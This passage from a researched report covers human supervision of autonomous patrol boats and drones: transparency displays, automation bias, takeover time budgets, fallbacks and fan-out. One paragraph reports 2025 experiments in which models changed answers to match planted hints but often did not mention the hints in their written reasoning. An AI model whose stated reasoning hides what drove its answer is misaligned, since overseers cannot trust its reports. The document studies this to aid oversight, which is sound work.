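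The group with the timeline also destroyed hostile aircraft later than the group with no aid. The group with the table showed a similar but weaker tendency and reported a higher mental load. In the 40 seconds after an interruption, participants spent only 5 to 7% of the time looking at the aids. Hodgetts and colleagues suspect that just having to decide whether to consult another display took up attention, so participants focused on too small a part of the screen. The harm to the ship's defence was not clearly greater in scenarios with an interruption, which fits the explanation that the extra display hindered participants throughout better than the explanation that it specifically hindered recovery.

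But the experiment gave the aids little chance to be useful. To isolate the effect of a break in concentration, the researchers made sure that no aircraft became hostile during the interruption or within 20 seconds of it. The table therefore showed returning supervisors nothing urgent, and it listed trivial changes alongside important ones. The results are a good guide to how much an aid burdens a busy person, but a much poorer guide to how much it helps when something important has happened.

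Hodgetts and colleagues suggest hiding the aids just after an interruption and bringing them back gradually, whereas St. John and Smallman advise showing more at that point. The advice probably differs because the jobs were different. The naval participants returned to a full workload and had to resume several tasks at once, while the supervisor of the boats has been nearly idle and returns to one question about one contact. A short history of that contact could help her, including where it came from, when it appeared and whether its course has changed. A log of everything four boats had recorded in fifteen minutes would be more like the crowded table in the naval experiment.

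### Summaries written by a language model

A change log leaves the last stage of recovery to the supervisor. A language model could turn the log into a short account of the situation, for example that a fast contact left the pilot station four minutes ago, has kept a steady course and will pass 300 metres from boat 3. This would give her the meaning of the changes and a projection as well as the facts. None of the experiments on logs, replays and timelines included such a summary, so they don't show how well one would work.

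Summaries can have some of the same errors as change logs. If a summary omits an event, the supervisor sees nothing that would make her look for it. She would also have trouble noticing the omission, because the absence that makes her need a summary also leaves her with few memories to check it against.

A language model that turns a log into prose can introduce errors. A log might list one contact that turned away at 14:20 and another that appeared at 14:31. If the model took them for the same vessel, it could write that the contact had turned back towards the boat, which would make a harmless vessel look determined to attack. That sentence would read as smoothly as a correct one. The model may also supply a motive or cause that nobody has established, for example by writing that a vessel is ignoring radio calls when its radio is off.

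The summary may also repeat the mistake that caused the alert. If the model receives only the classifier's label, it will describe a "hostile" contact, and the supervisor may mistake the description for a second opinion. She needs evidence independent of the label to judge whether it is right, such as the camera image or the contact's track since it left the harbour.

A long summary also takes too much time to read. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 60-word summary takes 15 of boat 3's twenty seconds, and the contact keeps moving while the supervisor reads. One sentence with the time of its latest data would be safer, especially if selecting each claim showed the contact and the original reading on the map, as selecting a row did in the 2005 table. She would have time to check perhaps one claim, so the display should start with the claim that matters most to the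 veto.

A test could use van der Kleij and colleagues' design, with and without an interruption, to compare a summary, a plain log and no aid. The researchers would have to plant omissions, merged contacts and false causes in some summaries and measure how often participants then made the wrong decision. They would also need long runs of correct summaries before the first error, to give complacency time to develop.

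## Showing what the system is doing, why, and how sure it is

A supervisor who knows what has changed around a boat must also find out how its software is responding. Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows a system's state, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) set out a model of transparency that many later experiments used. It lists what a machine should show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

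Suppose jamming cuts off boat 1's satellite signal, and its software starts estimating the boat's position from speed and heading. The three levels might look like this.

| Level | What it covers | What the display could show for boat 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Current state, goal and plan | No satellite position since 14:02. Estimating position from speed and heading. Staying on route. |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | Staying on route because the next turn is 400 metres short of the rocks. Estimate leaves out any current. |
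| 3 | Predicted outcome and uncertainty | Will turn at 14:06. Position should then be accurate to within 100 metres. |

The supervisor knows that the tide is running towards the rocks at one metre a second. In four minutes it will carry the boat 240 metres, so the boat will turn 160 metres from the rocks instead of 400. Level 1 gives her no reason to intervene, and level 3 might reassure her, because an error of 100 metres would still leave plenty of room. Only the remark about the current at level 2 lets her spot the mistake and see that the 100-metre figure is too small.

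Chen and colleagues think that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome (levels 1 and 3), not all three levels. That would suit boat 3's twenty-second window better than boat 1's problem, where the error is in the reasoning. Bhaskara's 2017 review for the Australian defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, pointed out that nobody had tested the suggestion.

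Chen and colleagues want transparency to help people accept a system's correct decisions and override its wrong ones. They do not expect it to make people trust the system more. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, trust should fall.

### Choosing between two plans

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with college students who directed simulated uncrewed vehicles to defend a base. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice. Before each mission, participants watched the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant. In three of the eight missions, plan A was the wrong choice because the agent had not taken something into account, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

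Every participant did eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, in text and in a chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty, by fading wedges and vehicle icons and by including notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays, and the gains between displays. The rates for the simplest display follow from these figures. The last row combines the acceptance and rejection rates, given that plan A was right in five out of eight missions.

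| Measure | Plans only | Reasons added | Uncertainty added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted plan A when it was right | about 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected plan A when it was wrong | about 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Correct choices overall | about 68% | about 80% | about 86% |

Participants with the simplest display did only slightly better than if they had accepted plan A every time, which would have been right in 63% of missions. Showing the system's reasons helped people both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Showing its uncertainty helped them reject bad plans but made little difference to accepting good ones. Response times and workload did not differ significantly between the displays.

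This is good evidence that transparency can help people use knowledge that the machine lacks, as the supervisor did with the tide. It is weaker evidence that transparency helps with failures inside the machine, because everything the display showed in support of the plans was accurate. If an enemy feeds boat 1 a false satellite position, the boat's reasons and predictions will be based on that position too.

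The agent was also wrong far more often than armed forces would tolerate. Participants with the fullest display still rejected 11% of good plans. If they did the same with an agent that was right 99% of the time, they would choose correctly about 89% of the time, which is worse than someone who accepted every plan. But they would probably learn to accept almost everything, and might well miss the one bad plan in a hundred.

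### When uncertainty helps

Showing uncertainty helped less in other experiments. Selkowitz and colleagues had participants watch for threats while keeping track of a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and anticipated its next state better when the display included predicted outcomes, such as how much fuel a detour would use. Marking those predictions as uncertain did not further improve awareness or trust, as Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*.

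The tasks may explain the difference. Mercado's participants, like a supervisor with a veto, had to decide whether to overrule a plan, so a doubtful assumption gave them a reason to recheck the intelligence messages. The robot's teammates answered questions about it and had no plan to reject.

People may not like displays of uncertainty even when these help. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles. When the display included uncertainty, performance rose but usability seemed to fall. But more detail does not always help, as Zhou's 2026 experiment with graded X-ray warnings suggested. A circle around boat 1's symbol that grows as the position estimate gets worse would take less effort to read than a percentage, and the supervisor could see whether the circle touched the rocks.

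### Transparency for people who have been out of the loop

Mercado's participants had been watching the vehicles and reading messages about them just before they had to choose. None of these experiments with uncrewed vehicles first left people nearly idle for hours, so they don't show whether displaying the system's reasons helps someone who has lost track of what it is doing.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) addressed the question more directly in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*. In their study, 22 undergraduates assigned uncrewed vehicles with an assistant's help and supervised a ship in a task adapted from van der Kleij and colleagues. The more transparent version showed how the assistant had calculated its scores and helped diagnose the ship's abnormal readings. With this version, accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%, workload fell, and participants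 reported fewer out-of-the-loop problems.

However, participants rated those problems themselves, and they had been working on short tasks throughout. The transparent version also gave them a calculation and a diagnosis that they would otherwise have had to produce, so it may have improved their answers without making them more aware of the situation.

Evidence from professionals is mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments with licensed crews in nuclear power plant simulators. Transparency appeared to help with automation of individual plant components, such as controllers and protective interlocks. The third experiment, in which automation carried out plant operating procedures, did not confirm the benefit. An autonomous patrol boat is more like that kind of automation than like a single controller.

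### Mode confusion

Even an attentive person can be wrong about which mode a system is in, a mistake called mode confusion. In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the same dial set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The display showed "−3.3" for the angle and "−33" for the rate. Airbus later changed it to show the rate in four digits.

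The most dangerous confusion for the boats' supervisor is about what happens if she does nothing. Suppose boat 4 needs her approval to intercept a contact during the ferry rush, while boat 3 still acts unless she vetoes it. She may leave boat 3's message unanswered because she thinks the boat is waiting for her approval, and it will then act. Using the same button for both boats would make this worse, for example if "Confirm" approved an interception on boat 4 but only acknowledged the message on boat 3.

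The display should state what the system will do next, as well as naming the mode. "Will intercept in 20 seconds unless stopped" is hard to confuse with "Will stay on patrol until you approve". In a simulator study that Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported in 2007, airline pilots often missed automatic mode changes and sometimes looked at a mode label without working out what it implied. If the software changes mode by itself, it should announce the change and give the reason, and the old and new modes should look different.

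The three-level model includes the system's plan but gives less attention to who has authority over it. In Joseph Lyons's 2013 account of transparency, which Bhaskara also reviews, the human and the robot need a shared understanding of who is responsible for each task and how autonomous the robot currently is. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extended the model in this direction and proposed letting people correct the agent's reasoning. The supervisor could then tell boat 1 about the tidal current and let it recalculate its turn, which might be quicker and safer than steering the boat herself.

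### The time it takes to read

Explanations take time to read, and a supervisor with a veto window has little time. Fuller displays did not slow decisions in Mercado's study. In a replication by Stowers and colleagues, which the 2018 article summarises, response times rose significantly with more information, but performance was again best with the fullest display.

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation by van de Merwe, deals with ships that avoid collisions automatically. Transparency affected awareness and task performance but not mental workload. In an experiment with 16 traffic situations, people took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. But with more transparency, complicated traffic no longer made that reasoning harder to follow. A few extra seconds are worth spending on a ship with minutes to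 spare, but they could use up much of boat 3's window.

Designers can move some of the reading to a quieter time. The supervisor could learn at the start of the watch which speeds and headings make boat 3 treat a contact as a threat. When the alert comes, the display would only have to show which of those conditions the contact met, next to the planned action and its likely result.

### Automation bias

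Explanations may also persuade people to accept bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system without properly checking other evidence. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system hasn't flagged.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, had participants guide a convoy with advice from a program called RoboLeader. In each scenario, RoboLeader recommended six route changes, four of them correct. One group received only the recommendations. A second group also received a reason for each, such as dense fog, and a third received both the reason and the time of the report it was based on.

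People who saw the reason for RoboLeader's recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw none. Adding the time of the report cancelled this benefit. The time was hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared. The group given only the reason performed best but trusted RoboLeader least, so a designer who judged the displays by trust would have picked the wrong one. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Reasons then helped little, and people who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse when given reasons.

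A 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem with AI advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that explainability went together with better performance as well as greater trust, but its participants saw the correct answer after every question and so could learn when to doubt the agent. A supervisor who vetoes an interception may never find out whether the contact was hostile.

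Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that these are failures of particular displays, since the model aims for better judgement, not more trust. Mercado's results show that a display can achieve that aim. Designers therefore have to test each display with both correct and incorrect advice. Asking the supervisor for her own view before showing her the software's label may also reduce the bias, although she could rarely give one in twenty seconds.

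### Reasons from learned systems

Xu's assistant could show the real calculation behind its advice because it worked from a formula. A neural network that classifies contacts decides through a very large number of numerical steps, which contain no short list of reasons. A language model can write a plausible reason, as the models in Christensen and colleagues' harbour tests did, but that reason may not be what determined its choice.

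In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, slipped hints into multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. When the models changed their answers to match a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Later that year METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints too complicated for the models to follow without working through them in writing. The models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used these hints.

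The two results are compatible, because written reasoning is a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the model needed that reasoning to get there. A model planning a long search for four boats may need to work through the plan in writing. It can probably label a single contact without doing so, and any reason it gives for the label could have been added afterward.

Engineers can check some of the software's stated reasons by changing the input. If the software reports that it classified a contact as hostile because of a gun on the deck, they can blank out that part of the image and run the classifier again. If the label stays the same, the gun probably did not determine it. They would have to do most of this testing before the patrol, since a veto window is too short.

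## Taking control in the time available

A takeover succeeds only if all of its steps fit into the time budget, which is the time between the onset of a problem and the moment when intervention no longer helps:

detection + link delay + noticing + rebuilding awareness + deciding + acting + taking effect ≤ time budget

Suppose boat 1 is heading for rocks 600 metres away at 20 knots when its position readings begin to diverge. It covers just over 10 metres a second, so the supervisor has about 58 seconds before it reaches them. The step times below are illustrative, but the 25 seconds for rebuilding awareness is close to the 23 seconds that people without an aid took to report a change after an interruption in the 2005 airspace experiment.

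| Step | Seconds | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The boat detects the disagreement | 5 | 5 |
| Signals cross the link, both ways | 2 | 7 |
| The supervisor notices the alert | 5 | 12 |
| She rebuilds her awareness | 25 | 37 |
| She decides what to do | 10 | 47 |
| She enters a command and the boat turns away | 15 | 62 |

The takeover fails by about four seconds. At 10 knots the boat would take 117 seconds to reach the rocks, and the same takeover would succeed with 55 seconds to spare. A planner can therefore give the supervisor more time to take over by ordering lower speeds near hazards in advance.

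The same calculation applies to boat 3, where the time available is the twenty-second veto window and detection is complete before the window opens. With these step times, the supervisor would need 42 seconds before she could make an informed veto. In twenty seconds, she can only allow or stop the interception without knowing which is right.

A link delay of one second in each direction sets a supervisor back by more than two seconds if she steers by hand. Suppose her boat is heading for a buoy at 20 knots. When her screen shows the boat 20 metres from the buoy, it is really about 10 metres away, and it reaches the buoy as her command arrives. Satellite links can have delays of about this length, which is one reason why a crew near the runway usually lands aircraft such as the Predator. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell found that people working a remote arm over a delayed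 link moved it a little and then waited to see the result. A boat keeps moving while its supervisor waits, so it is safer to send it a heading or an order to stop, which it can carry out using its own up-to-date readings.

### How quickly drivers respond

The largest body of data on takeovers comes from automated driving. The car steers itself until it reaches its limits, then asks the driver to take over. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. This leaves out the time the car takes to detect the problem and the time the driver then takes to deal with it.

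*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all using driving simulators. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. Age made no consistent difference.

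Liang, Calvert and van Lint's *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), a review of 100 articles, reports average takeover times for drivers ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown to the handover, so they had no reason to hurry.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers with no emergency. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either monitored the car or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those who were reading took longer and varied more. The longest times partly reflect how long people chose to take. In the earlier experiments that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, average takeover times also rose with the time available, from 1.14 seconds when drivers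 had three seconds to 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

A designer therefore can't treat 2.72 seconds as a fixed human response time. The figure is also an average of averages, and Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton likewise asks designers to accommodate the full range of response times.

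For boat 1, suppose the whole sequence takes 62 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, and the times follow a bell curve. A budget of 62 seconds would be too short half the time. To cover 95% of takeovers, it would have to be about 87 seconds. Real takeover times include more very slow responses than a bell curve would, so even 87 seconds might not be enough.

### Touching the controls and being in control

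Drivers can take the controls long before they are driving normally. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. After most requests to take over, they did so in about four seconds. But it often took them 20 seconds or more to resume their normal pattern of looking at the road, and up to 30 seconds for their steering to settle. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that a driver may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after taking control. They also cite a 2014 study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, in which drivers took around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely.

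The figure for looking at the road is probably too high because the researchers used a running average over 17 seconds, which at first still includes time when the driver was looking at the tablet. Even a driver who looked only at the road from the moment of takeover could have needed about 12 seconds to reach the 70% threshold. The steering result does not depend on that average, but it comes from a drop in variation among only 20 people.

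Neither measure shows when the drivers understood the traffic around them. Schwarz and colleagues did not try to measure situation awareness, and treated visual attention as the minimum needed to regain it. The time needed to understand a situation is therefore less certain than the time needed to touch the controls, but it matters more for a veto.

How long the manoeuvre itself takes depends on the hazard. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) timed 38 drivers in a simulator from their first input until they had cleared the hazard or stopped. This took about 15 seconds when a pedestrian walked into the road and 8.6 seconds when a crashed car blocked a lane. Conversation or a memory task before the takeover made no significant difference. But these tasks left the drivers' eyes free, so the result does not contradict the delays that Zhang and colleagues found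 with visual tasks.

Recordings from real roads show that danger can keep growing after a driver takes over from automation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers in cars whose drivers were supposed to watch the road throughout. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. The time to collision is how long the car would take to hit that vehicle if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

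The gap was already closing when the drivers took over, and the automation might have done no better, so this does not show that the drivers made things worse. But even drivers who were already supervising the car needed time to widen the gap again. An evaluation that ended when the automation disengaged would miss the most dangerous moment in many of these takeovers.

### From the driver's seat to the control room

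A driver has several advantages over a remote supervisor. She is already in the vehicle, facing the road, with the controls in front of her. She can feel the vehicle brake and swerve, and she probably drives often. The supervisor of the boats first has to find out which boat requires intervention and open the right view, and everything she sees is slightly out of date.

Most of the driving experiments also tested the easier case, in which the car alerts the driver to take over. Drivers received such an alert in 93% of the takeover times in the 2019 meta-analysis. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of such experiments, found that silent failures significantly affect takeover time. Designers should not use times from announced takeovers to plan for faults that the supervisor must notice without an alert.

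In other ways, the supervisor may be better off than a driver. In open water she often has minutes to act, whereas a driver on a motorway has seconds. She may also need to give only one order, such as to stop, after which the boat can keep itself steady. In that case she avoids the half minute of unsettled steering that a driver goes through. If she has to steer by hand over a delayed link, she could take longer to settle down than a driver does.

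The drivers' times are therefore a poor basis for a military time budget. Their wide range of responses, and the delay between touching the controls and resolving the danger, are more likely to apply to military supervisors. Getting figures for a particular control room would require timing its supervisors on their own displays, after long quiet periods and over a realistic communications link.

### Earlier warnings

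An earlier alert gives the human more time to take control. Some current cars alert their drivers much too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports road tests of two cars in situations that made them leave their lanes. On average, one car requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Drivers who waited for these requests would have had almost no chance of responding in time.

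How early an alert can come depends on how far ahead the system can detect trouble. At 120 km/h, a warning seven seconds before an obstacle requires the car to recognise it from 233 metres away. Experimenters have commonly given drivers seven seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers still had low situation awareness with that much time. The studies they compared recommended allowing 5 to 15 seconds, which on average left a 6-second buffer beyond the 2.65 seconds drivers took to respond.

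Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget for each takeover by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. They warn against making it too long, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. For a supervisor, the prediction would have to include the time she needs to rebuild her awareness, and the physiological estimates from 2025 are too rough to predict that time.

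Staged alerts are a simpler approach. Before a motorway exit, Schwarz and colleagues gave drivers a notice, a caution and then an urgent alert, ten seconds apart. The largest group took control after about 22 seconds, just after the urgent alert began. They may have spent the first 20 seconds studying the road or still answering trivia questions. The supervisor's first alert should therefore prompt a small, useful action, such as opening the view of boat 1. She would then start to rebuild her awareness before she had to decide anything.

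### Fallback states

A vehicle can also gain time by entering a fallback state. The simulated car in the trivia experiment would have slowed down and pulled over if its driver had not responded, but this never happened. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites researchers who found that drivers in some situations had almost no chance of regaining stable control, and who recommended stopping the car automatically without asking the driver to take over.

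If boat 1 begins to stop as soon as it detects the fault, it will already have covered about 50 metres. If it needs another 150 metres to stop, it will then be 400 metres from the rocks, and a tide of one metre a second will carry it there in just under seven minutes. That leaves plenty of time for the supervisor's 62-second takeover. But stopping only postpones the danger, so the alert should show how long the fallback will remain safe.

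The right fallback depends on where the vehicle is and what has failed. A boat that stops in a ferry lane becomes an obstacle. An aircraft can circle, but only while it has fuel. Boat 1 cannot follow an order to return along its last track if it cannot determine its position, but it can probably still stop, or steer by compass into deeper water. Designers therefore need to check that each fallback works without the part whose failure triggers it, though an undetected failure will not trigger any fallback.

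Fallbacks also create a military weakness. An enemy who learns that the boats stop when they lose satellite signals can clear a patrol line with a jammer. False alarms could have much the same effect, because a detector with 999 false alarms in 100,000 checks would repeatedly stop the boat unnecessarily. Slowing to 10 knots at the first sign of trouble, and stopping only if the trouble persists, would interrupt the patrol less and still double the time available.

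### When no fallback is safe

Under missile attack, waiting may be the most dangerous choice. A radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at a height of five metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in about 93 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, or about 31 seconds at 900 metres a second. In the example of boat 1, the supervisor took 40 seconds to notice, rebuild awareness and decide. Even a faster supervisor would have to leave time for the defending weapon to reach the missile.

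Holding fire is the obvious fallback for a weapon, and it protects an airliner or a friendly aircraft that the system has mistaken for a threat. But if the contact is a missile, the ship may be lost. Firing by default risks destroying an innocent aircraft, as when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. If p is the probability that the contact is a missile, the expected harm from holding fire is p times the harm of a hit, and the expected harm from firing is (1 − p) times the harm of destroying an innocent aircraft. Commanders have to compare the two before the watch begins, because nobody will have time during the attack, and again if war breaks out, because p rises.

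More human judgment then has to come before the engagement. A supervisor can restrict automatic fire to certain directions, speeds and heights, and switch it off when friendly aircraft are due. She will know more about the situation when she sets these limits than she could work out in 31 seconds. But the limits only cover cases somebody has thought of, and she has to keep them up to date.

### Handing over less at once

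A supervisor needs less time to take control if she takes over only one function. On boat 1, she could choose a new heading while the software kept controlling the engine and avoiding other vessels. She would then need to understand the boat's position and the nearby rocks, but not the state of every system on board. The display has to show clearly which functions she controls and which the software controls. Otherwise, she may think the software is still avoiding other vessels when it has handed that over too, leaving nobody to avoid them. The controllers who discussed the aircraft without a radio had a similar worry about mixing two kinds of control in one airspace.

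Some functions are hard to separate. Turning a boat at speed may also require slowing it down, so a supervisor who controls only the heading could order a turn that is unsafe at the speed set by the speed controller. Designers have to divide control so that the supervisor and the system each have a task they can complete.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed another way to save time, which they compared to a sports team calling a play. In their 2007 account of delegation, the human and the automation share a set of named plans, or plays. The supervisor calls a play with a word or a button, adds details such as a place or a limit if needed, and leaves the rest to the vehicle. For boat 1, a play called "Deep water" might mean turning away from the shore by compass, slowing to five knots and reporting the depth. If this cut the time for deciding from 10 seconds to 5, and the time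 for acting and taking effect from 15 to 10, the takeover would last 52 seconds and just fit the original time budget.

Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested plays in 2005, in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants performed better when they could use both plays and direct control of the robots' routes than when they could use only one, although their workload rose slightly. In another experiment, flexible control helped people with four robots but gave no benefit with eight. Choosing among more ways to intervene also takes time. Because the participants had already been playing the game, the experiments do not show how well someone would pick a play after hours of inactivity.

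The supervisor still needs situation awareness to choose the right play. If she calls "Deep water" when a ferry is approaching from the seaward side, the boat will turn towards the ferry. The display could show the planned path and any contacts near it before she confirms the play.

### The Nogales crash

A takeover can also go wrong because the controls are in the wrong state. At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, eight hours after takeoff. Nobody on the ground was injured (AeroSafety World, 2007).

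FlightGlobal reported that the control station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew the aircraft from the first, and a payload operator controlled the sensors from the second. Both had a lever that could shut off the engine's fuel, but while the second console was operating the camera, its lever adjusted the camera's iris, and its position had no effect on the engine.

During the flight, the first console locked up, and the pilot switched control to the second. The checklist called for pushing the second console's lever forward before switching, to match the first console's lever. accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries* records that he did not use the checklist and that the lever was in the fuel cut-off position when the second console took over, which stopped the engine.

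The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground station so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a set course until the crew regained contact. Without engine power, it could not climb. It sank too low for the ground station's direct radio link, and the crew could not restore contact.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the probable cause was the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the control station. It also listed repeated, unresolved console lockups and the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures as factors. Because the console had locked up before, its operators had good reason to expect this kind of handover and to practise it.

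Process engineers have long designed controllers for "bumpless transfer", in which the new controller starts from the settings already in force so that the handover changes nothing. The Predator's second console instead applied the setting of its own lever. If it had kept the existing fuel setting until the pilot moved the lever to match, the engine would have kept running even though he skipped the checklist.

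## One supervisor and many vehicles

The control station for the Predator that crashed at Nogales had two consoles for one aircraft. Armed forces adopt management by exception partly so that one person can supervise many vehicles. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance.

### Calculating fan-out

Robotics researchers first calculated fan-out for ground robots, from two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. Suppose a patrol boat can run for 600 seconds on its own and then needs 80 seconds of the supervisor's attention. Each boat goes through a cycle of 680 seconds, and she can fit 8.5 interactions of 80 seconds into that cycle. In general:

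fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With 8.5 boats, she would be busy for her entire watch. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying under that threshold would limit her to about six boats. False alarms would lower the limit further, because she has to deal with them too.

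The formula also assumes that she turns to each boat the moment it needs her. In practice, a boat may have to wait, either in a queue because she is busy with another boat or because she hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each boat waits 120 seconds, the supervisor's fan-out falls from 8.5 to 4. Suppose the boat spends 30 of those seconds in a queue and the other 90 pass before she notices the problem. Eliminating the queue would raise her fan-out to only about 4.5, while a display that made every problem immediately obvious would raise it to about 6.5.

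Waiting time is harder to use in a formula than neglect time because it depends on the number of vehicles. A single boat never queues, and waits measured with four boats don't predict waits with eight very well. While one boat is in a queue, the supervisor is working on another, so the formula counts some of her time twice. The formula is more useful for comparing designs than for setting an exact number, and Cummings and Mitchell intended it only as an upper limit.

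### An experiment with a 30-second veto

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in the simulation with four identical strike aircraft that Mitchell and colleagues described in 2005. The 12 participants were 20 to 42 years old, and nine were active-duty or trainee officers. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operational experience with uncrewed ones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events, such as a new target or a threat on the route, and one with 13. Each session compressed a strike lasting several hours, so participants had little time to get bored.

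Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The most basic listed the schedule in a table, and the second showed it as a coloured timeline. The third also highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to spread out the work. With these three versions, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves. The fourth version armed and fired them automatically, but announced each action 30 seconds in advance so that the participant could veto it.

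| Why an aircraft was waiting | Average wait (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant had not noticed the problem | 264 | 240 |
| The participant was busy with another aircraft | 35 | 43 |
| The participant was working on the problem | 82 | 58 |

These figures appear to be totals for a whole session, not the lengths of single waits. If so, unnoticed problems would account for about 69% of all waiting time, which fits the 63% that Cummings and Mitchell report for the quieter session and the 72% they report for the busier one.

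Cummings and Mitchell then calculated fan-out for the busier session with and without waiting time. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36% under management by exception and by up to 67% with the other versions. For the supervisor with a fan-out of 8.5 boats, the same reductions would lower it to about 5.4 and 2.8. Even when the software handled the weapons, participants left aircraft waiting because they hadn't noticed a problem elsewhere in the plan.

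Only three people used each version, so one inattentive participant could change the result for a whole level of automation. The level of automation had no significant overall effect on waiting caused by unnoticed problems (p = 0.144). In one comparison from the busier session, there was significantly less of this waiting under management by exception than with the version that made recommendations. The experiment is fair evidence that unnoticed problems cause more delay than queues, but weak evidence that management by exception reduces them by any particular amount.

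The researchers counted a wait as a queue if the participant was busy with another aircraft and then turned promptly to the one that was waiting. Any other wait in which the participant was not working on the problem counted as unnoticed, even if the participant had knowingly given up on the aircraft. One overwhelmed participant left an aircraft circling for more than seven minutes, longer than the average total for unnoticed problems in a session.

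Mitchell and colleagues found that sessions with more unnoticed waiting had much lower performance scores (correlation −0.89). Part of this correlation was built in, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds to the waiting time. They conclude that there is a clear upper limit to the number of vehicles a person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. The formula does not imply such a limit. If better software raised a boat's neglect time to 6,000 seconds while interaction and waiting still took 200 seconds together, fan-out would be 31. A fixed limit would require people to take longer to notice problems as the boats became more independent. Research on complacency makes that plausible, but this experiment did not vary the number of aircraft or their neglect time.

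### Help with planning, vetoes and mistakes

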